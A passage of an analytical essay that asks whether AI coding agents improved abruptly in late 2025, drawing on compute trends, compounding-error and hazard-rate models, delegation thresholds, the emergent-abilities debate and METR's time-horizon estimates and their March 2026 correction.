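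They then compared two whole designs at a range of sizes. The older one, the LSTM, processes text one word after another. The transformer, introduced in 2017 and used in today's language models, processes a whole passage at once. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times less to reach a higher level. This advantage grows with scale, and extrapolating to the amount of compute used in 2023 suggests that the transformer needs 352 times less compute than the LSTM.

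A second innovation, a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, adds a factor of 3.7. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Amodei and others published scaling laws which implied that developers should put most of their extra compute into larger models. Later work found that they had misjudged the exponents, partly because their models were small, and that developers should increase the amount of text as fast as the size of the model. Together the two innovations account for 88 per cent of the doublings in efficiency that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. They conclude that methods improve more in jumps than smoothly, with long periods of refinement between rare changes of design.

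Their total is 3,360, which is still a factor of 6.5 below the earlier estimate, and they extrapolate a very long way from models with fewer than 30 million parameters. Hardly anyone has studied how to train LSTMs well at scale, so better settings might narrow the gap between LSTMs and transformers. But their basic point does not depend on the exact multiplier. Ho and colleagues also credit the transformer alone with a factor of 60, about 40 per cent of the doublings in their estimate.

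This finding weakens the case for a smooth trend less than it first seems to. Because the transformer's advantage grows with scale, developers who train ever larger transformers appear to become more efficient every year, even if they invent nothing new. In one of Gundlach and colleagues' calculations, a series of transformers with an unchanging design gains 63 per cent a year in efficiency relative to the LSTM. The same series shows no yearly gain relative to a slightly simpler transformer, because it is always twice as efficient. One sudden invention plus steady growth in compute can thus produce years of smooth progress, at a rate that depends on which older method is used for comparison.

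Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that the benefits of reinforcement learning also grow with scale, but their study covers only innovations up to 2023. If they are right, a method introduced in 2024 would have produced modest gains at first and larger ones as developers spent more on it. That would look like faster improvement starting in 2024 rather than a jump in November 2025.

### From inputs to abilities

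Scaling laws describe a model's error in predicting text, and the usual form is

error = E + A × C^(−α)

where C is training compute, E is the part of the error that no amount of compute removes, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to the data. Gundlach and colleagues measured α at about 0.093 for transformers. Ten times the compute therefore removes about 19 per cent of the avoidable error, and a year of fivefold growth removes about 14 per cent. This is as smooth as Amodei says. But the equation contains no term for repairing software or completing a long task, and a steady fall in prediction error could bring those abilities gradually or all at once. His claim about every measurable cognitive skill goes well beyond what the equation establishes.

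Better models also don't always take more training compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with less compute than GPT-4.5, released that February. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, produced Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI. But the programmers who reported a sudden change that winter mostly credited models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so the size of the training run probably wasn't what set those models apart.

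Reasoning models are the most likely source of a sudden improvement. Ho and Arden Berg, cited by Gundlach and colleagues, estimate that the shift to reasoning models was equivalent to an increase of up to tenfold in the compute used for ordinary training on text. At fivefold growth a year, a tenfold increase is about 17 months of progress from one change of method. However, a model that writes out long reasoning needs much more computing power each time someone uses it, and figures for training compute don't include this.

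Total training compute can also grow at a steady rate while developers change what they use it for. Suppose, for illustration, that a company's training compute grows fivefold in a year, in line with the trend, while the share used for reinforcement learning rises from 2 to 20 per cent. The compute used for reinforcement learning then grows fiftyfold. Developers turned to reinforcement learning from 2024, and Willison thinks a year of it on coding tasks produced the improvement he saw in November.

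The compute record is evidence against one version of the sharp-break reading, that a sudden rise in computing power made agents work at the end of 2025. It also gives a good reason to have expected better models in 2026 than in 2025, whatever programmers thought of the old ones. It is much weaker evidence about how evenly agents improved. Compute grew at least as fast in the 2010s, before there were any language-model agents to measure, and when progress on Epoch AI's capability index sped up in 2024, the long-run growth rate of training compute stayed at about fivefold a year. Since the same steady growth has accompanied both slower and faster progress, it can't be used to tell whether progress sped up in late 2025.

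## How steady improvement can look sudden, and how a break can be hidden

Agents could improve at a perfectly steady pace and still seem to start working all at once. Suppose an agent has a job of 100 steps, and a single mistake at any step ruins it. Every six months a new model halves the agent's error rate per step. The agent's chance of finishing the job is its chance of getting one step right, multiplied by itself 100 times. With invented error rates, the results are:

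| Model | Errors per step | Success on the 100-step job | Steps it can complete half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2% | 13% | 34 |
| Second | 1% | 37% | 69 |
| Third | 0.5% | 61% | 138 |
| Fourth | 0.25% | 78% | 277 |

A person who only ever gives agents this job would see them go from hopeless to fairly good in a year and a half. That person would have missed the earlier progress, because the two previous models, with error rates of 8 and 4 per cent, would have finished the job only about once in 4,000 attempts and once in 60. A researcher who tracks the last column for the same four models sees a number that doubles every six months, as it always did. Someone who tests those models one step at a time gets scores of 98, 99, 99.5 and 99.75 per cent, and may conclude that progress is running out.

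But each halving of the error rate adds at most 25 percentage points to the success rate (from 25 to 50 per cent), because the new success rate is roughly the square root of the old one. Compounding errors can therefore explain how agents went from bad to good over a year or so, but they can't by themselves explain why Karpathy changed his mind within a couple of months. Explaining that also requires an unusually large improvement in the model, or something about how people decide when to use an agent.

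### Small errors over long tasks

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give the general formula. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, the number of steps it can complete with probability s is

H = ln s ÷ ln p

For p = 0.99 and s = 0.5, this gives 69 steps, as in the table. When p is close to 1, H is almost exactly inversely proportional to the error rate, which is why halving the error rate doubles the length. Sinha and colleagues conclude that short tests are a poor guide to progress, because ever smaller gains in accuracy per step can produce exponential growth in the length of tasks an agent can complete.

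The formula assumes that the error rate is the same at every step, that errors are independent, and that the agent never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time, but the accuracy of Qwen3-32B, the best model in that experiment, fell below 50 per cent within 15 turns.

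The models also made more errors as they went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain more or fewer wrong totals. The more wrong totals the record contained, the more new mistakes the models made, and larger models had the same problem. But reasoning models' accuracy at the hundredth turn stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong.

Reasoning also lets a model do more steps in one go. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, could not complete even a few steps when it had to answer directly, while its reasoning version, R1, managed more than 100. A change of method can therefore produce a real jump in task length, but this one came with the first reasoning models, well before November 2025. Among the reasoning models tested, GPT-5 could do 2,176 steps with at least 80 per cent success, and the next best, Claude Sonnet 4, could do 432. If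 their error rates were constant, GPT-5 made about one error in 10,000 steps and Claude Sonnet 4 about one in 2,000, so a test of single steps would hardly distinguish them. The task is artificial, and Sinha and colleagues treat success on it as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world jobs.

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's data. In his model an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that it is equally likely to fail in each minute that a human would need for the task, if it has not failed already. Its success rate on a task of length t is then

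success = 2^(−t ÷ h)

where h is its 50 per cent time horizon, which acts like the half-life of a radioactive substance. Doubling the length of the task squares the success rate. An agent that finishes half of its one-hour tasks finishes a quarter of its two-hour tasks and about 6 per cent of its four-hour tasks. Ord used the model to explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice. With a 50 per cent chance of getting through Monday, it has a 25 per cent chance of getting through both Monday and Tuesday.

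Under this model, people who require different success rates will disagree by years about when agents began to work. The time horizon for 80 per cent success is about a third of the horizon for 50 per cent. For 90 per cent it is about a seventh, and for 99 per cent about a seventieth. Ord calculated that, at METR's original doubling time of seven months, agents reach 80 per cent success on tasks of a given length about one year after they reach 50 per cent, 90 per cent after about two years, and 99 per cent after about four. A shorter doubling time shrinks these gaps in proportion.

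Ord found that his curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own, with one adjustable number per agent instead of two. It predicted that the 80 per cent horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet would be 0.32 times its 50 per cent horizon, and METR's estimates of 15 and 59 minutes give a ratio of 0.25. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) offers separate support from 10,664 runs, in which a constant failure rate per step gave the best fit for 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, strong models stayed almost perfect up to some critical length and then failed.

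### Recovery from errors, and easy and hard tasks

Real agents sometimes notice and fix their mistakes. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) compares about 30 failed runs by an older GPT-4 model with about 30 by a newer model. The newer model was much better at adapting after a mistake, while the older one tended to repeat the action that had failed.

In the 100-step job, only the errors that the agent fails to catch then matter. With an error rate of 1 per cent, an agent that catches half its errors finishes 61 per cent of the jobs, and one that catches nine in ten finishes 90 per cent. The length of job it can finish half the time rises from 138 steps to 693. That gain is larger than a year of progress in the example, and if it came with a single model, it would appear as a jump in level on any measure of long tasks. Karpathy's remark about the new models'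 tenacity fits this explanation but is weak evidence for it.

If agents recover from errors, their hazard rate may also fall as a task goes on. Ord abandoned the constant rate in February 2026 after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data:

success = exp(−(t ÷ λ)^k)

Here λ sets the scale and k the shape. The hazard rate is constant if k is 1, falls during the task if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Ord reports in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that k was below 1 for every model and usually around 0.6, compared with 0.37 for humans. Newer models had larger values of λ but much the same k. A k of 0.6 makes the puzzle about late 2025 slightly harder, because doubling the time horizon then adds at most about 15 percentage points to the success rate on tasks of a given length, compared with 25 under the constant-hazard model.

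However, a falling hazard in data from many tasks can come from mixing easy and hard ones, so it doesn't show that agents recover from errors. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with an error rate of 0.1 per cent per step, and half are hard, with 5 per cent. The agent finishes 79 per cent of ten-step tasks overall. If all tasks were equally hard, it would then finish 10 per cent of hundred-step ones. Instead it finishes 46 per cent, because it still completes about 90 per cent of the easy ones. The hazard seems to fall, even though the agent is as likely to fail at the last step of any given task as at the first. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

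Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that no curve of the kind METR or Hamilton fitted can rule out a hazard that rises within each task. Zhao then compares repeated runs of the same tasks, and for the best models the middle estimates of k are roughly 2 to 2.5. If k were 2 on a particular task, doubling the time horizon could raise the success rate on it by as much as 47 percentage points, from 16 to 63 per cent. A programmer who gives an agent the same sort of job every day could then see it go from mostly failing to mostly succeeding with one new model, while the average success rate over many kinds of task rose gradually.

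The evidence for this attractive explanation of that winter is weak. Zhao's paper is a preprint, and its assumptions can't be verified from the data. In METR's newer task set, the result for the best models disappears when the analysis includes only tasks that METR timed people doing.

### When delegation starts to pay

People don't adjust their use of an agent in exact proportion to its success rate. They hand over a job if the expected benefit exceeds the cost of instructing the agent and checking its work. Suppose the 100-step job takes an hour by hand, and that if the agent fails, its user has to do the whole job anyway. Delegating then saves, on average,

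minutes saved = 60 × success rate − minutes spent instructing and checking

Three people with the same job but different checking costs would get these results:

| Model | Success | Saved if instructing and checking take 10 minutes | If they take 30 minutes | If they take 45 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 13% | −2 | −22 | −37 |
| Second | 37% | 12 | −8 | −23 |
| Third | 61% | 26 | 6 | −9 |
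| Fourth | 78% | 37 | 17 | 2 |

Delegating a job saves time once the agent's success rate exceeds the time spent instructing and checking it divided by the time the job takes by hand. The person with quick checks therefore starts delegating with the second model, the next person with the third, and the last with the fourth. Each goes from giving the agent none of these jobs to giving it all of them, so each has reason to say that agents suddenly started to work.

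Retrying failed jobs leaves the threshold in the same place if every attempt is independent. The average number of attempts needed is one divided by the agent's success rate, and the user has to give instructions and check the result each time. But retrying usually helps less than that, because repeated runs of the same task mostly end the same way. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports this pattern. Undetected mistakes raise the threshold, sometimes by a lot. A bug in a hobby project may do no harm, but the same bug in a payment system could cancel the savings from hundreds of successful jobs.

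An agent's cost advantage over a human also shrinks as jobs get longer. In *The Half-Life Tax*, an interactive model of the costs of using agents, a human's cost per success rises in proportion to the length of the job. An agent's rises faster if its hazard rate is constant, because a longer job costs more per attempt and also fails more often. At any date there is a length beyond which the agent isn't worth using. As models improve, that length increases, and agents become worth using for one kind of job after another.

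The threshold can also move while the model stays the same. If a better harness cuts the time spent instructing and checking the agent from 45 minutes to 30, the third model in the table becomes worth using for someone who had rejected it. Learning to write better instructions, or trusting the agent enough to check less, has the same effect. This could explain why the excitement about Opus 4.5 came weeks after its release.

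Thresholds explain why each person changed their mind abruptly, but not why so many did so in the same winter. If programmers vary widely in the jobs they do and in how much effort it takes them to check an agent's work, they should change their minds at different times over a year or two, and total use should grow smoothly. For so many to change their minds at about the same time, many programmers must have had similar thresholds, or something must have pushed many of them past their thresholds at once. The new models, the price cut and the Christmas break could all have done this.

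### Chess engines, horses and new employees

Andy Jones, a researcher at Anthropic, argues in his essay *Horses* (2025) that steady improvement can have sudden effects. Engines improved steadily for some two centuries with little effect on the number of horses, and then most of the horses in the United States disappeared between 1930 and 1950. Jones sees the same pattern in chess, where he concludes that computers progressed steadily but reached human level suddenly. ArnoldIT's *AI, Horses, and Chess Masters* (2026) quotes his figures. Computers improved by about 50 Elo points a year for 40 years from 1985. In 2000 a grandmaster could expect to win 90 per cent of games against a computer, and ten years later would lose 90 per cent.

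Elo is a rating system in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts their results:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(gap ÷ 400))

The gap is the opponent's rating minus the player's own. The formula turns a rating that can rise indefinitely into a result that can't exceed 100 per cent, just as the 100-step job does with the error rate. Jones's figures are slightly inconsistent. At 50 points a year, a computer gains 500 points in a decade, enough to lower the human's expected score from 81 to 19 per cent. A fall from 90 to 10 per cent would take about 15 years. His argument still holds, but the "sudden" changes in these examples take ten to twenty years.

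Jones's third example, from his own experience, is a much faster change. In 2024 he and other early employees answered about 4,000 questions a month from new hires, according to the passage in The Watershed's *The Weeking #4*. That December Claude became good enough to answer some of them, and six months later he was getting 80 per cent fewer questions. ArnoldIT adds that Claude was answering 30,000 a month by the time of the essay. New staff evidently asked far more questions once they could ask without interrupting anyone, so use grew much more than the number of people could have. Claude began to cross this threshold a full year before the one programmers report. This supports the idea that different kinds of work reach their thresholds at different dates, though a company that makes Claude is unusually willing to use it.

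### The dispute about emergent abilities

A few years earlier, AI researchers had already argued about apparent jumps in ability as models got larger. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei, Yi Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so it could not be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. For example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers until they reached 13 billion parameters, and then scored far better.

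Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the scoring. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, its chance of getting all five digits of an answer right is p⁵. As p rises from 50 to 70 to 90 per cent, that chance rises from 3 to 17 to 59 per cent. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the right one, performance improved smoothly with model size. More than 92 per cent of the supposedly emergent abilities in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two scoring methods. The researchers also made image-recognition models appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough scoring method.

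Wei answered that in arithmetic, people want the exact answer, so exact scoring measures the ability they care about. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues raised a different objection in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They compared models by their error in predicting text instead of by size, and on some tests performance stayed at the level of guessing until that error fell below a certain value. This happened even when scoring gave partial credit, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain every jump.

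Researchers could test this on the agents of late 2025 by measuring, in the same runs, both how far each agent got before its first uncorrected mistake and whether it finished. If the first measure rises smoothly while the number of finished jobs leaps, the leap comes from compounding. If both leap, the agent itself changed abruptly. Wei's reply applies in either case, because someone who needs a working program gains little from one that is 90 per cent finished.

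### How a chart can hide a break

Readers can also make the opposite mistake and miss a real jump because the chart looks smooth. A logarithmic axis that runs from one second to 16 hours covers nearly 16 doublings. A model twice as good as the trend predicted would sit only 6 per cent of the chart's height above the line, and few readers would notice. Yet that doubling could raise the success rate on someone's usual job from 25 to 50 per cent.

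A change in slope is even harder to spot. If the doubling time falls from seven months to four, the time horizon is 56 per cent above the old trend after six months and takes over nine months to reach twice the old trend. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) says that the error bars on its estimates have historically been about a factor of two in each direction and are wider for models such as Opus 4.5. It also says that Claude's true horizon could have been 3.5 hours or 6.5. With error bars of a factor of two, such a slope change beginning in November 2025 could have stayed within a single measurement's error bars until August 2026. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Still, Jonas Moss's *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* finds that steady exponential growth and accelerating growth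 fit METR's data equally well.

Infrequent releases hide what happens between them. Suppose developers make no progress for eleven months and a year's worth in the twelfth. If they release one model at the start of the year and the next at the end, both points lie exactly on the old trend line, and the chart shows neither the pause nor the jump. The choice of starting date can also hide a break, as it does for training compute.

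A series that contains only record-breaking models leaves out some improvements that matter to users. Suppose one company's best agent manages 100-minute tasks and a rival's improves from 20 minutes to 90. The frontier doesn't move, but the rival's customers can now delegate jobs more than four times as long. The frontier also doesn't move if last year's best performance becomes available at a fifth of the price. Lucky measurements can hide improvements too. If a model with a true horizon of 100 minutes happens to score 150, and its successor scores its true 140, the successor sets no record and the series omits a real gain of 40 per cent.

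Scores with a ceiling can even make an acceleration look like a slowdown. In the example at the start of this section, suppose that after the fourth model, each new model has a quarter of the previous one's error rate instead of half. Success on the 100-step job then goes from 78 to 94 to 98 per cent, so the gains shrink from 16 points to about 5. Meanwhile, the number of steps the agent can complete half the time goes from 277 to 1,109 to 4,436. Averaging across skills can also hide a large improvement in one of them. If success at coding rises from 40 to 80 per cent and nine other skills stay the same, the average of the ten rises by only 4 points.

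### Whether capability has a natural scale

The choice of axis can create or conceal a break, and Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no axis is the right one. Calling one model a big leap and another a small step requires an interval scale, on which each unit is the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius is the same amount of warming. Benchmark scores only rank models. If you score 6 out of 10 on a maths test and I score 4, you are probably better at maths than I am, but that doesn't mean you are 50 per cent better.

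Lewis argues that more elaborate measures still have this problem. The Epoch Capabilities Index assumes that one particular S-shaped curve connects a model's capability to its score on each benchmark. Under that assumption, going from 27 to 50 per cent is one unit of improvement and going from 50 to 88 per cent is two. Other curves fit the data about as well and would give different units. Epoch AI claims that its index is linear in capability, and the general shape of the trend changes little with the choice of curve. Lewis replies that this stability is weak reassurance, because a plain ranking of the models gives nearly the same picture (the correlation is about 0.97), and a ranking is a bad measure of speed. A company with a much better model could move the top rank up by one if it released the model all at once, or by 100 if it released the same improvement in 100 small instalments.

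METR's time horizon is measured in minutes, which have a true zero and equal units. But if capability were proportional to minutes, the step from Opus 4.5 to its successor, Opus 4.6, which Lewis puts at 293 and 719 minutes, would be larger than all the progress in computing up to Opus 4.5, which would be strange. Lewis suggests that the exponential growth comes from the tasks rather than the models, because the time a person needs rises exponentially with a task's difficulty. A steady rise in ability would then produce exponential growth in the time horizon. In METR's data, each additional 6 per cent of tasks solved does correspond to about one doubling of the time horizon.

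Equal steps on a logarithmic scale of task length aren't equal steps in difficulty either. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult METR's tasks are for AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between two minutes and thirty. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

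Lewis applies his argument to the faster growth since 2024 in both METR's and Epoch AI's measures. Many new benchmarks for maths, coding and long reasoning arrived that year, and they separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than older tests do. METR's task set also combines very short tasks with longer ones, and the trend steepens at about the score where the two groups meet. Both measures could therefore have bent upwards without any change in the pace of progress. He calls this far from conclusive, since a real speed-up would produce the same pattern.

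Even if Lewis is right, much remains meaningful. Stretching or squeezing an axis never changes which of two models is better or when each came out. The claim "No agent before November could do this job, and one released in November could" is still meaningful because it concerns only order and dates. So are an agent's success rate on a fixed set of jobs, the cost of a finished job, and the number of months by which one company trails another. Lewis considers economic measures the least bad, because what customers will pay for an upgrade at least shows what it is worth to them. Karpathy's claim that agents started to work in December is therefore easier to defend than the claim that progress doubled in speed, which is meaningless unless the scale is specified.

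Lewis also allows that people may have reacted late. He thinks agentic coding has changed software engineering, yet METR's curve stayed on trend through Opus 4.5. He suggests that earlier models, perhaps Opus 4.1 or o3, may already have been good enough, and that products and habits took time to catch up.

Companies behind the frontier can help show whether a change in slope is real. If the bend comes from the scoring scale, it occurs at a particular score, so a company that reaches that score a year later should show the bend a year later. If progress sped up across the industry, every company's line should bend at about the same date, whatever its score. The check is imperfect because a real acceleration at the leading company might also take a year to spread as other companies copy its methods.

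## The length of task that agents can complete

METR gives models from before and after November 2025 largely the same tasks, so its time horizon measure is better suited to this question than usage records are. The measure also has no maximum score, although METR's supply of long tasks limits how far it can measure. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), reasoning that agents struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single action. METR also found that the time a task takes an expert strongly predicts whether a model will complete it.

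### From timed people to a time horizon

METR first times skilled people on its tasks. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. METR typically collects about four human attempts per task, but for 29 per cent of tasks it has no usable times and relies on an expert's estimate. The 228 tasks in the current set range from a second to more than 20 hours.

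Next, an agent attempts every task six to eight times, and a program marks each attempt as pass or fail. METR chooses the harness for each model after trials on a separate set of practice tasks, so some of the gain from one model to the next may come from the harness.

METR then fits a curve to the model's results:

success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50 per cent time horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Against the logarithm of task length, this is an S-shaped curve running downwards. The fitting program looks for the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely, and it gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones. The 80 per cent horizon follows from the same two numbers:

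80 per cent horizon = h × (1 ÷ 4)^(1 ÷ β)

With h at 12 hours and β at 0.6, the model succeeds at 82 per cent of one-hour tasks and 40 per cent of 24-hour tasks, and its 80 per cent horizon is 71 minutes. If β were 1, the 80 per cent horizon would be three hours. METR gets an interval around each estimate by repeatedly resampling the task families, tasks and attempts at random and refitting the curve each time.

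A two-hour horizon refers to the time a capable newcomer to the project, such as a freelance contractor, would need for the task. Someone who already knew the project would need less, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success on a particular two-hour task can also be far from 50%. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

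### The series and its doubling times

The series begins with GPT-2 in February 2019, which could do tasks that take a person a few seconds. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 tasks to 228 and measured 14 models again. These are some of the estimates on the enlarged set:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon (minutes) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
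| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 | 3–10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 320 | 170–729 |

GPT-4o came out 14 months after GPT-4 and was hardly better. The time horizon then grew about twelvefold in the roughly nine months between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a little over fivefold in the nine months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5. Growth was therefore faster between mid-2024 and early 2025, when companies released the first reasoning models, than over the rest of 2025.

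METR's doubling times show the same change of pace:

| Models included | Original task set | Enlarged task set | Growth per year on the enlarged set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6× |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7× |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17× |

METR kept the old estimates for models from before 2023 in both columns. Growth is faster when measured from later starting dates, as one would expect after a slope change. The current version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* says only that the trend may have accelerated since 2024. The enlarged set has just 11 frontier models, so the fastest figure is based on very few data points.

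The estimates also depend on which tasks METR uses. When it changed the set of tasks, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent. This made the trend steeper, although the models had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

Observers had noticed faster growth well before the winter. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that task length was doubling around every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically. He had seen reasonable arguments that a large expansion of reinforcement learning would let agents complete eight-hour tasks by then, but GPT-5 reached a little over two hours on METR's tasks at the time. He concluded that progress in 2025 had been somewhat faster than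 before, without any very large jumps.

The growth rate is more trustworthy than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But taking account of people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies the human time for every task by the same factor moves the whole line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. The slope would be wrong if METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people, but ErnestScribbler could not check whether it had.

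### From GPT-5 to Opus 4.5

If agents improved abruptly in November 2025, the models released that month should stand well above the line through earlier ones. METR's estimates allow several comparisons, and the doubling times in the last column follow from the formula given earlier:

| From | To | Task set | Minutes | Days between releases | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Opus 4.5 | Enlarged | 214 → 320 | 109 | 188 days |
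| GPT-5 | Opus 4.5 | Original | 138 → 289 | 109 | 102 days |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Original | 138 → 173 | 104 | 319 days |
| Opus 4 | Opus 4.5 | Enlarged | 101 → 320 | 186 | 112 days |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Original | 122 → 289 | 56 | 45 days |

Neither the original task set nor the enlarged one shows a jump above the recent trend between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. On the enlarged set, the frontier horizon grew at about its average pace since 2019, and more slowly than the trends since 2023 and 2024. Extended from GPT-5, those three trends predict horizons of 314, 381 and 502 minutes for 24 November, and Opus 4.5's measured horizon was 320 minutes. Growth between the two models was much faster on the original tasks, mainly because GPT-5 scored much lower on them, but it only matched that set's trend since 2024.

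OpenAI's November model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, increased the time horizon even less. METR evaluated the model for its release, initially estimated its horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, and called it an on-trend, incremental improvement.

But these estimates are too imprecise to rule out a jump. If GPT-5's 214 minutes were exactly right, the bottom of Opus 4.5's interval would make it worse than GPT-5, and the top would mean a doubling time of 62 days. The upper end of Opus 4.5's interval was 4.4 times the estimate on the original task set, and adding long tasks reduced that to 2.3 times. Both models faced the same tasks, so the difference between them is more certain than two separate intervals suggest. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that the intervals of GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months later and was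 obviously more capable. If one doubling corresponds to about 6 per cent of the tasks, as Lewis found, the step from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 amounts to roughly eight tasks out of 228.

Programmers who moved from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 in November could have experienced a real jump while the best available agents stayed on trend. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 only eight weeks after Sonnet 4.5, and its horizon on the original tasks was 2.4 times as long. When METR later reran the same tasks on different testing software, the ratio was 1.6. Either is a large increase for eight weeks, and larger than the difference Willison noticed when he went back to Sonnet.

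### Opus 4.6 and the March correction

METR added GPT-5.2, the December model that Willison and Fowler both name, on 4 February 2026, and Opus 4.6 on 20 February. Opus 4.6 had come out about two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally either. In January she had extended the trend to the end of 2026, which gave somewhat less than 20 hours, and then raised her forecast to 24 because recent progress might have been faster. By early March, when she wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

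On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in its fitting program, which had penalised large values of β and so made every curve slightly too flat (METR, 2026). A strong model passes most of the short tasks, so most of the data lie to the left of its 50 per cent point, and a flatter curve through those data crosses 50 per cent further to the right. The mistake therefore lengthened the horizons of strong models and tended to shorten those of weak ones, which made growth look a little faster than it was. Correcting it cut recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 20 per cent.

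Estimates from before and after the correction are therefore not comparable. All the figures in the tables above predate it, as does the first published estimate for GPT-5.2. (Opus 4.6 still had the longest horizon on 20 March, which puts GPT-5.2 below 12 hours.) The correction lowers the estimate for Opus 4.5 from 320 minutes to 293, and the corrected estimate for Opus 4.6 is 719. The corrected estimates show growth by a factor of 2.5, whereas comparing the old 320 with the new 719 gives 2.2.

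An increase by a factor of 2.5 in two and a half months means a doubling time of about eight weeks, much shorter than in any of METR's trends. This looks like a break from the older trend, which Opus 4.5 did not show, but a few tasks account for much of the increase. About 15 per cent of METR's tasks are public. Excluding them changes most models' horizons by 5 to 10 per cent, but lowers Opus 4.6's by 40 per cent, to 7 hours 11 minutes. The difference comes almost entirely from RE-Bench, a group of five machine-learning research tasks that mostly reward optimisation. On four of these tasks, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0 to 50 per cent of its attempts and Opus 4.6 in 86 to 100 per cent.

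Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR considers the scores legitimate because Opus 4.6 does well on optimisation in general. But if Opus 4.5's horizon changes by no more than 10 per cent without the public tasks, the doubling time between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 is between 100 and 180 days, which would be an ordinary rate of improvement.

The two steps of that winter also look less unusual together. Over the roughly six months between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, the time horizon doubled every 90 to 105 days if the correction lowers GPT-5's 214 minutes by 0 to 20 per cent. That is close to the trend since 2024. Progress was slower than the trend up to November and faster afterwards, as can happen over short periods when progress comes in steps. Some evidence from outside the time-horizon data does point to a change of pace. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic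 using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found faster growth in Anthropic's benchmark scores since October 2025.

### The 80 per cent series

Willison's claim that agents went from "often-work to mostly-work" is about reliability. If agents mainly became more reliable at tasks they could already sometimes do, the 80 per cent horizon should have grown faster than the 50 per cent horizon in late 2025.

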